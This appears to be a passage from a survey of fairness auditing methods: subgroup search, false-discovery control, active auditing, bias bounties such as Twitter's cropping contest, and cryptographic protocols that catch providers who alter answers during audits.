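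The same equivalence suggests that auditors could use ordinary learning methods in practice, because these often do well on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues found that they could effectively audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes using fast regression methods. *Distribution Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (2024) points out that efficient algorithms exist for one class of rules if the data follow a bell-shaped distribution. Hiring data are mostly categorical, so they may not meet this condition. Other researchers use subset scanning, which *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes as searching large collections of subgroups for those with anomalous results.

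A search also needs a way to weigh a large gap in a small group against a small gap in a large one. Kearns and colleagues multiply the group's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. By that measure, a 20-point gap affecting 2% of applicants scores 0.004, and a 4-point gap affecting 20% of them scores 0.008. The weighting keeps the search from flagging chance gaps in tiny groups, but it also gives low priority to severe treatment of small minorities.

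Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Suppose a tool rejects 80% of all applicants. If it rejects all 13 members of a subgroup, the result is still not significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce it 5.5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the significance boundary for groups of different sizes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same problem for developers. As subgroups get finer, the uncertainty of each estimate grows larger than the disparity, and a developer who trains a model to remove every apparent disparity fits it to noise.

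### Controlling false alarms

Searching many subgroups, like making 40 comparisons in the CV audit, produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 subgroups of a perfectly fair model at the 5% level, about five will look significant.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0036, and two of the racial gaps they had found were no longer significant. With 100 subgroups, the threshold would be 0.0005, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but means testers would miss many real disparities.

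The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, averaged over many audits. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for subgroups. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

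and flags the groups ranked 1 to $k$. Here $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05, that there are 100 subgroups, and that these are the five smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold for that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 |

If every later p-value is also above its threshold, the largest rank that qualifies is 4, so the auditor flags the first four groups. These include the third group, even though its p-value is slightly above its own threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would flag only the first two.

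Kline and colleagues used a related method on their 108 employers and named 23 as discriminating against Black applicants. The false discovery rate was 5%, so they expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake. A regulator deciding whom to investigate would probably find this list more useful than a shorter one with no mistakes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and in some cases when they are related. Tests can be related because subgroups often overlap. For example, Black women count among both women and Black applicants. A stricter version of the procedure works however the tests are related, but with 100 tests it divides every threshold by about five.

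Corrections of this kind do not help with very large samples, such as the pooled pymetrics data, in which even small disparities are statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore tests whether a group's disparity exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether it differs from zero. One of its simulated audits applies a tolerance of 0.25 to 26 groups at once, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

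### Letting each answer guide the next query

The methods described so far fix their inputs in advance. That can waste queries when the auditor pays for each one or the provider limits how many are allowed. In active auditing, the auditor uses each answer to help choose the next query.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing models that give scores. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known, such as comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. The audit tests whether the model separates toxic from harmless comments equally well for two groups. For each group, the AUC is the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The audit estimates the difference between the two groups' AUCs.

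The auditor sends a small balanced sample of texts to the model and trains two much smaller language models to imitate its scores. Both must fit the scores received so far, but one is trained to have the largest gap between groups that those scores allow, and the other the smallest. The real model's gap should lie between these two. The auditor then finds the texts on which the two imitations disagree most and sends those to the real model. The new scores rule out some possible imitations, which narrows the range. The auditor repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

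Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two systems and averaged the results over 20 runs. One was a comment classifier they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies and had a gap between men and women of roughly 0.02 to 0.045. They compared their method with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

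| System audited | Target error | Queries, active auditing | Queries, stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comment classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row comes from a system with a large planted bias. On the commercial model, the active method reduced queries about fivefold at the strict target and only slightly at the loose one, and it did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. An error of 0.02 is also large relative to a gap of 0.02 to 0.045, so 340 queries might not be enough to tell whether the gap matters.

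Active auditing has other drawbacks. It deliberately selects unusual queries, so a simple average of the answers would mislead, and the method has to adjust for each group's share of the full pool. It also needs correct labels, which outsiders often lack. Repeatedly training the imitations takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues admit conflicts with their goal of helping auditors who have little money. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating a fairness gap.

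*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* describes a method in which each query contains one person from each group, and the provider returns only the differences between the model's decisions about them. With two groups the answer is 1, 0 or −1, and the average over many random pairs is the demographic parity gap. The auditor never sees an individual decision, which makes the model harder to copy. On three standard datasets, with ten runs each, the method's error after 1,000 queries was generally smaller than that of two simpler methods, except when one of those methods reconstructed the model exactly.

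These probes also show where a disparity is concentrated. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the estimated disparities were larger for non-Caucasian people with several previous arrests. A provider could use that finding to look for the cause, which a single overall figure would not allow. But the researchers trained the audited models themselves. A real provider would have to build an interface that returns comparisons, and would have to answer honestly, although the method tolerates some altered answers.

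### Asking a crowd what matters

An automated search can turn up more disparities than anyone has time to investigate. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues asked whether ordinary people could help choose which ones to investigate.

The researchers first had GPT-5.4 write everyday scenarios based on a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. Each scenario had two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The same model then played 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an option for each person. The researchers kept the scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly, which left 506 cases covering all 17 of the survey's main categories of activity.

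The collection cannot show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They tried 804 combinations of activity and trait, rewrote failed scenarios up to three times, and did not correct for the number of tests. Chance could account for up to about 150 of the 506 cases. Most are probably real, since two other models put the groups in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 cases the researchers repeated. But with only 20 invented people per group, Lehr's rule suggests the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 45 percentage points or more when choices are evenly split.

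The researchers then recruited 500 US adults, showed them two cases at a time, and asked which one should have priority for review. The participants made 8,010 choices about 306 cases. Their priorities tracked the size of the measured disparity only for political ideology, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlations for race and gender identity were near zero, at 0.04 and 0.06. This may be because most cases in the collection had large disparities, so participants were often comparing a large disparity with a slightly larger one.

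Other features mattered more to participants, who prioritized higher-stakes decisions and cases in which every invented member of a group made the same choice, which many saw as a sign of stereotyping. But when different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers had to pool thousands of choices to identify 36 cases that the crowd clearly ranked higher and 34 that it ranked lower.

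A more serious weakness, evident in the written explanations, is that participants tended to pass over a disparity if it matched what they already believed about a group. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. Although every non-binary character in one of these cases made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, the crowd ranked it 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking and deliberately including people from the groups that the cases portray.

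## Paying outsiders to find bias

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find disparities, whereas Alexander and colleagues asked people to rank disparities that a program had already found. The idea comes from the bug bounty, an offer of money for reports of security flaws. Google, Starbucks, the US Department of Defense and hundreds of other organisations run bug bounties, according to *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a report by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI. A few companies have extended the format beyond security. Rockstar Games, for example, used it to find systematic errors in software that flags cheating players.

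*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the proposal to pay for reports of bias to two articles from 2018. Twitter held the first public contest in 2021.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter cropped image previews with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. In 2020 many users complained that the model favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter tested it, published its analysis and code in May 2021, and began to show standard-sized photos uncropped.

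Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had thought of a bias contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that she received an email about submitting ideas for the 2021 conference only about seven weeks before it began. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, to examine the saliency model and the code that turned its predictions into crops. Entries opened on 30 July and closed on 6 August. Entrants had to go beyond Twitter's own analysis. They submitted a written explanation, a suggested score, and the code and images needed to reproduce the harm.

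At the same conference, Microsoft and Nvidia offered rewards to hackers who could alter computer viruses so that Microsoft's AI detectors missed them, as Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021) reported. Judges in that contest only had to check whether the detectors missed the virus. Twitter had to decide how serious each bias was, so it wrote a scoring rubric, which Kucenko and colleagues describe.

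Four judges first scored each entry by type of harm, giving more points for unintentional harms, which arise from ordinary pictures, than for intentional ones, which require a doctored picture. In both categories, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation scored higher than reputational, psychological or economic harm. The judges then applied multipliers that raised the score if the harm was severe, affected many users or involved several traits at once, and if the entrant had justified it well, demonstrated it conclusively or shown creativity. They also considered how likely an unintentional harm was to occur and how easy an intentional one was to carry out.

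Twitter paid $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for third, plus $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries, for a total of $7,000. The winner, a PhD student in computer science, edited computer-generated faces and showed that the model favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones. HALT AI, a company, came second for showing that the model tended to crop out elderly and disabled people. The third-place entrant, a technology and human rights researcher, tested bilingual memes and found that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic, 9to5Mac reported. The most innovative entry showed that the model favoured emoji with light skin tones.

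These findings support the claim that outsiders notice things a company's staff miss, but they are less useful as measurements. The first-place winner thought a week was too short for rigorous work and pointed out that some harms come from a system's design rather than from mistakes in it, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

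The Algorithmic Justice League criticised the scoring for giving more points to harms that affect more people, which leaves entrants with less reason to look for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The subgroup search by Kearns and colleagues has the same drawback. The League also wanted clearer definitions and better reasons for ranking some harms above others. Twitter never published the winners' scores, so nobody else could learn how the rubric worked in practice. It also did not reward the users whose complaints had exposed the problem.

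Critics also disagreed about how open the contest was. Kucenko and colleagues classify it as "open box", meaning entrants had more access than the public normally gets. Lopez, in a conference article they summarise, objected that entrants could feed in images and get back heat maps, scores and crops, but could not see how the model produced them. By that description, entrants had close to black-box access, though they could run the model themselves.

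The pay was low. The prize money averaged roughly $230 per participant for a week's work, and about 25 participants won nothing. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch said companies pay more for security flaws because they have clear financial and regulatory incentives to fix them. The people a biased algorithm harms are often not paying customers, and regulators rarely enforce the rules.

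### Design choices and the programmes that followed

Kenway and colleagues list several decisions that anyone setting up a bounty has to make. The first is which organisations to target. A voluntary programme accepts reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them, while an adversarial one also accepts reports about those that have not.

Organisers also have to choose how to pay. Under a bounty, a hunter who searches carefully and finds nothing earns nothing, and the second person to report a flaw usually earns nothing either. A contractor earns the fee whatever the search finds. A bounty that draws no reports is weak evidence that a system is fair, since hunters may have spent their time on something more likely to pay.

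Organisers also choose who controls publication. Twitter let entrants publish their findings without its approval after a set date. Other programmes require coordinated disclosure, and some forbid publication. Kenway and colleagues found that commercial bug-bounty platforms tend to favour the companies being tested when deciding whether a report can be published, because of how the platforms make money.

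The remaining choices include who may take part, which systems and flaws are in scope, and how much access participants get. Kucenko and colleagues used the list to compare the five programmes they found in a November 2024 search. US organisations ran all five as time-limited contests. The stated prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000.

| Organiser | Task | Access | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|
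| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in its image-cropping model | Model and code | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | 15,000 images | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model | Chat window only | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find bias in clients' language models, by invitation | Client decides | Depends on the bias |
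| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests, on language models, extremist images and tree planting | Datasets | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

The Defense Department's contest was the most like a bug bounty. Entrants tried to get discriminatory answers out of a chat interface, which required no coding experience. The first-place winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The department called this the first of two contests, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of the second.

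Two of the other programmes gave most entrants tasks other than finding flaws in a deployed system. Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit whose founders had run Twitter's contest, asked entrants to build a fairer model from scratch. It told OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, that it had soft commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023. The survey did not find those bounties or any announcement of the first contest's winners. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, mostly asked entrants to fill gaps in datasets or train classifiers. None of the public contests tested a hiring or credit model.

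Humane Intelligence has continued to run bias bounties since the survey's search ended. Its *Bias Bounty* page lists a contest in October and November 2025 on making video-conferencing software more accessible to neurodivergent people. The group then moved its programme to Zindi, a data-science platform with users in more than 185 countries, to cut costs and standardise the scoring. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge*, with $10,000 in prizes, was due to run from 28 August to 31 October 2026. The challenge concerns gaps in map data, and each entrant receives a scorecard comparing, for example, rural areas with urban ones.

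In 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, began offering a bounty of $100 for each published human text of at least 300 words that its detector wrongly flags, and $1,000 to the first person who finds a longer one from 2020 or earlier. Such errors are easy to verify, but one false alarm cannot show whether the detector makes more mistakes with some groups, such as people writing in a second language.

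Forrester, a market research firm, predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022, but by the time of the survey, Twitter was still the only company to have held one for its own AI tool. Companies may fear that a bounty looks like an admission of bias, or that it will show that the model needs to be rebuilt. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?* points out that they also need staff to deal with duplicate and disputed reports. Higher rewards attract more hunters, but also more careless reports.

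### Paying for a better model

Twitter's judges had to assess each entry by hand. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty whose entries a computer can judge, using a much narrower definition of bias. A model is biased against a group if some other model would make fewer errors on that group.

A hunter submits two programs. The first, $g$, takes a person's data and determines whether that person belongs to the group. The second, $h$, is a replacement model for the group. Submitting $g$ instead of a list of bad decisions prevents hunters from picking out a few unlucky cases. Submitting $h$ proves that improvement is possible, since hunters should not be rewarded for reporting errors that no model could avoid, such as a face-recognition model's errors on blurry photographs.

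Let $f$ be the current model, $\mu$ the group's share of the population, and $\Delta$ the amount by which $h$ lowers the error rate within the group. If both are above zero, the pair $(g, h)$ is a *certificate of sub-optimality*, a proof that $f$ is not as accurate as it could be. The company then updates its model:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } g \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

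Decisions about everyone outside the group stay the same, so the total error rate falls by exactly $\mu\Delta$. If a group makes up 10% of the data and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, total error falls by $0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$, or one percentage point.

This lets the company cap its costs in advance. Suppose it rewards only fixes that cut total error by at least $\epsilon$, and the model starts with an error rate of $\ell_0$. Error can't fall below zero, so the number of rewards $T$ has a limit:

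$$T \le \frac{\ell_0}{\epsilon} = \frac{0.25}{0.01} = 25$$

If a model starts at 25% error, the company can pay at most 25 rewards for one-point improvements. At $1,000 per point, it will never owe more than $25,000, and it will probably owe much less because few models can reach zero error.

The calculation assumes that the company knows the true error rates, but the company can only estimate them from data. It therefore checks each pair on held-out cases that the hunters have not seen. Hunters could still learn about those cases by submitting many variations and noting which ones pass, much as a provider could keep retrying an audit. To limit this, the company tells them only whether it accepted each submission. It accepts any fix with a measured gain of at least three-quarters of $\epsilon$. With enough held-out cases, this rule almost certainly accepts every fix worth $\epsilon$, and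 every accepted fix is worth at least half of $\epsilon$. This lower minimum gain doubles the maximum number of accepted fixes in the example to 50.

The number of cases needed for this guarantee is very large. For $U$ submissions and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, it is

$$n \ge \frac{65 \ln(2U/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}$$

With 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and a one-point threshold, $n$ is about 690 million, while the whole pymetrics dataset has 4.2 million applications. Allowing a million submissions instead of 1,000 raises $n$ by only about two-thirds, but halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by eight. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention more sophisticated methods that would reduce $n$ about tenfold in this example. The formula covers the worst case. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, but the company would lose the guarantee by using them.

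### Keeping old fixes in place

After several updates, the model is a list of groups, newest first, each with its own model. To make a decision, the program goes down the list and uses the model for the first group that includes the person. If no group matches, it uses the original model.

A fix for one group can make the model worse for an overlapping group. Suppose one hunter improves the model for women over 60, and another later submits a fix for everyone over 50. The second fix goes to the top of the list and may be worse for women over 60, even if it helps the larger group on average. So after each update, the program checks whether any earlier version of the model did noticeably better on a group already in the list. If so, it adds an entry at the top that sends members of that group back to the earlier version. The entry points to a lower place in the list, which avoids storing a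 second copy of the old model. The result is called a *pointer decision list*.

The repairs guarantee that a group's error rate will not end up more than $\epsilon/\mu$ above the lowest it has reached since the process began. This is useful for large groups. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, with $\epsilon$ at one point, the margin is ten points, enough to cancel the whole improvement from 30% to 20%. For a group of 1%, the margin is 100 points, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

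### Census experiments and a class trial

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on 2018 US census data, predicting employment in New York, income in Oregon, health coverage in Texas and travel time in Florida. The datasets ranged from about 22,000 to 197,000 people. The researchers began with a deliberately crude model, then proposed a separate decision tree for each of 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, and used a fifth of the data to check the proposals.

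Once a group was on the list, its error on the checking data did not rise again, so the method did better than its guarantee. Repairs were common. Groups not yet on the list had no protection against rising error. In Oregon, for example, the error rate for Native people rose significantly when the program added fixes for young and middle-aged people.

The order of submissions also mattered. In New York, the program accepted separate models for men and women in one order and rejected both in another. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points. Submission order could therefore change how a company's model treats one group while barely changing its overall accuracy.

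In 2022 the researchers tried the framework in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania, with 83 students in 36 teams. Students could look for groups in any way they liked. Nearly all of the most successful teams combined their own ideas or data analysis with automated methods, and they did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. This is modest evidence for involving people, because it comes from an informal report on one class.

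One of the best teams made 15 accepted updates and reduced total error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Almost all of the reduction came from the first two, a new model for men and another for women:

| Group | Share of data | Error before | Error after | Reward at $1,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | about $5,900 |
| Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | about $5,100 |
| Over-30s working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% | 14.5% | about $17 |

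The students received no money; the last column applies the payment rule to their results. Men and women had similar error rates before the updates, so most of the hypothetical reward would have been for replacing a poor model with one that worked better for everybody. The unpaid family workers gained eight points, nearly as much as the other two groups, but the team that found them would have earned only $17 because the payment rule, like Twitter's rubric, favours large groups. Some of the smallest gains may be noise, because the students could see their results on the held-out data and the class version had no protection against repeated guessing.

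### What bounty hunters cannot reach

The framework rewards accuracy, which may do little to reduce gaps in selection rates. Hunters would have nothing to report about a perfect predictor, yet the one in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.4. An employer that adopted the students' first two fixes would also be using different models for men and women, which could lead to a disparate treatment claim.

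Missing data cause a different problem, which Globus-Harris and colleagues regard as their main limitation. Hunters can only find errors that appear in the data the company holds. Suppose the only recent immigrants in a lender's records had unusually strong finances. The model may perform well on them and badly on others who apply later, but no submission can show this because the held-out cases have the same gap. Selective labels create the same kind of gap.

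Missing features are harder to notice. If rent payments would predict how well tenants repay a loan, but the lender never recorded them, no bounty hunter can build a much better model for tenants from the existing data. Under the framework, the current model would then count as the best available. If error for a group stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that at least suggests where the lender should collect more information. Checking new data that a hunter supplies is an unsolved problem, because the company has no held-out cases to compare it with.

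The provider's choice of what to include in a bounty can matter more than any of this. Twitter offered a model it had already studied and partly retired. Kayser-Bril pointed out that the algorithms behind its timeline and targeted advertising, which matter far more, stayed closed. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives, summarised by Kucenko and colleagues, saw a conflict of interest in companies running their own bounties and wanted the affected communities to own them. A community could choose a more important system to test, but it would still need access, and its bounty hunters would need a safe harbour, a promise from the company not to sue them for testing.

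## Checking that the audited answers are the real ones

The testing methods described so far mostly rely on the provider's answers being genuine. Entrants in Twitter's contest could run the model themselves, but most auditors send inputs to an interface that the provider controls, or study records that the provider selects. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. The provider therefore knows when it is being tested, and one that cares more about passing than about learning whether its system is biased could change its answers for the audit.

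That leaves the auditor with three problems to rule out. The audited model may not be the deployed one, especially if the provider switches models after the audit. The answers the auditor receives may differ from those that ordinary users get. The data the provider hands over may not represent the people the system judges.

A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), found that Meta repeatedly ran the searches it believed Japanese regulators were using to find scam ads in its public ad library, and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. Meta replied that this misled nobody because it also removed the ads from its platforms.

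### How few answers decide a verdict

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many false answers it takes to overturn a failed audit. Let $d$ be the true demographic parity gap among the people in the audit, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap the auditor will accept, and $n_{\min}$ the number of people in the smaller group. The number of false answers is at least

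$$m = (d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

rounded up. In an audit of 400 people, with 200 in each group, one answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Two changed answers therefore move the gap by 0.01, which could turn 0.11 into 0.10 and a fail into a pass. Unequal groups make the verdict more fragile still. If one group has only 40 of the 400 people, a single answer in that group moves the gap by 0.025.

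An auditor can look for false answers with verification queries, which are audit inputs whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider's answer to one of them is wrong, the auditor has caught the alteration. The chance of catching at least one is

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of audit queries, $m$ the number of altered answers, $k$ the number of verification queries, and $q$ the probability that the provider cannot tell a verification query from any other.

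Suppose that $n$ is 400, $k$ is 20 and $q$ is 1, so the provider recognises none of the verification queries. If two answers (0.5%) are altered, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one ($1-0.995^{20}$), and if 40 (10%) are altered, the chance is about 88% ($1-0.9^{20}$). If the provider recognises one verification query in five, the 88% falls to 81%.

More verification queries help, but small alterations remain hard to catch. If two of 400 answers were false, the auditor would need to know about 310 of the answers beforehand to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. An auditor who already knew that many would have little need for the provider's help.

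A better protection against small alterations is to report the margin of error and treat results near the limit as inconclusive, which removes most of the benefit of altering two answers. With 200 people per group and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about five percentage points, so even an honest audit cannot distinguish a gap of 0.11 from one of 0.10.

### Where the known answers come from

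An auditor can best verify the answers by using queries that the deployed system has already answered for someone else. Those earlier answers might come from a public version of the service or from applicants who share their results. Paying people to label the inputs is easier, but the labels show the correct answers, which a model sometimes gets wrong even when nobody has altered its output for the audit.

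Under the detection formula, any mismatch counts as proof of alteration, so errors in the auditor's reference answers can lead to false accusations. If 5% of those answers are wrong, an honest provider will show at least one mismatch in 20 verification queries about 64% of the time.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that allows for such errors. The auditor compares the official audit interface with a second source that the provider does not control, such as the website that users see. The two sources may record different things. For example, the audit interface may have a field for gender, while the website shows only a CV with a first name. The auditor uses outside data to estimate how often the two sources would appear to disagree if the provider were honest, and raises an alarm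 only if they disagree significantly more often. The estimate must not come from the provider, since an inflated estimate would hide real discrepancies.

They simulated an audit of a model that predicts income and has an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. The auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. It used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checking and detected the deception 70% of the time. This is encouraging for such a crude second source, but the test assumes that the provider does not recognise the auditor on the public website.

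### Hiding which answers count

A provider can change just two answers only if it knows which 400 will count. Godinot and colleagues' protocol, published in August 2026, hides that information. It is called an oblivious audit and has three steps:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs, and the provider records its model's answer to every one.
2. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
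3. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample and compares it with the limit.

The second step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without its owner learning which entry it was. Suppose the provider has recorded the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 only in the third place, and encrypts each number. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same place and adds up the results, using an encryption scheme that allows this without decryption. The sum is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can read. The provider does the same calculation whichever answer the auditor wants, so it learns nothing about the choice.

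In the version Godinot and colleagues chose, the provider must also set its answers in advance with a commitment, a cryptographic value that would expose any later change. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

Their main theorem concerns a provider that wants to pass with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is enough for the provider to alter this many answers in the candidate set:

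$$m = \left(d_C-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

Here $d_C$ is the true gap in the candidate set, $N_{\min}$ is the size of its smaller group, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of people from the smaller group in the hidden sample. The square root is a safety margin that the provider needs because it doesn't know the sample and has to allow for an unlucky draw. If it knew the sample, it could aim for exactly the permitted gap.

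In the earlier audit of 400 people, the true gap is 0.11 and the limit is 0.10. If the auditor draws the sample from 2,000 candidates, half in each group, the safety margin for a 95% chance of passing is about 0.21. This is larger than the limit, so even removing the gap completely would not satisfy the theorem. Removing it would take 110 altered answers, or 5.5% of the candidate set. Twenty verification queries would detect the changes about 68% of the time, compared with 10% in the ordinary audit.

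The chance of detecting cheating depends on the share of answers that were altered, so a larger candidate set does not by itself make detection easier. Ten altered answers among 2,000 are the same share as two among 400. A larger set helps because the provider is uncertain and has to overcorrect to be sure of passing. The theorem gives a sufficient number of alterations, not the minimum, and a provider willing to risk failing could make fewer.

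Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets, covering credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. They assumed a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap, and an auditor with up to 50 verification queries. These are four of their seven cases, with 50 verification queries:

| Data and trait | True gap | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
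|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In most of the seven cases, the oblivious audit nearly doubled the chance of detection, largely because of the set-up. By the theorem's formula, the safety margin exceeded the limit in every case, so for the oblivious audit the researchers counted the alterations needed to remove the whole gap, and for the ordinary audit those needed to remove half of it. A different assumption about how much the provider wanted to hide would have changed the improvement.

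The cryptographic lookups are fast when the database is small. At one bit per answer, a 128-kibibyte database holds about a million yes-or-no decisions. Looking up an entry in a database of that size took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data, so 400 lookups would take less than half a second. For an 8-gibibyte database, each lookup took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial set-up, and the provider also has to run its model on every candidate.

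The protocol has two larger limitations. Both sides know the candidate set, so a provider can still treat the people in it differently from everyone else. If the set is unrepresentative, a pass is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants. Godinot and colleagues suggest having the model process encrypted inputs instead, which would remove the need for a shared list, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for now. The provider also has to cooperate, so the protocol suits a regulator better than an uninvited outsider.

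### Comparing answers with prior knowledge

An auditor who has no answers from the deployed system may still know what plausible answers look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues studied an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known outcomes. This auditor checks whether the provider's answers are fair and whether they match the known outcomes about as well as a competent model's would.

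The earlier example shows why this can work. In it, 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B were qualified, so any set of answers that selects both groups at the same rate must be wrong about at least 30 of the 200 people, or 15%. If good models for the task are wrong about only 10%, perfectly equal selection rates are suspicious.

However, they are not proof of deception. A provider might really have accepted more errors to equalise its selection rates. The method rules this out by assuming that an honest provider's model always stays within the auditor's error limit. The method also fails when the known outcomes show no disparity, because fair answers need not contradict those outcomes.

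The auditor has to keep the reference cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. A public benchmark is therefore a poor reference.

They tested the method on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities, with between 100 and 5,000 queries. When the task was to detect whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the number of queries grew. In the other three tests, a provider could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor used. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models rarely make mistakes and the auditor can set a strict error limit. Job performance and loan repayment are much harder to predict, so the method would probably leave more room for deception in hiring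 and credit.

### Several auditors working together

One auditor may not have enough realistic inputs, or enough people from each group. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) simulated auditors who each studied a different trait, such as gender or age, in the same system. When two auditors shared their queries and answers, the average error in their estimates fell by 17% to 25%.

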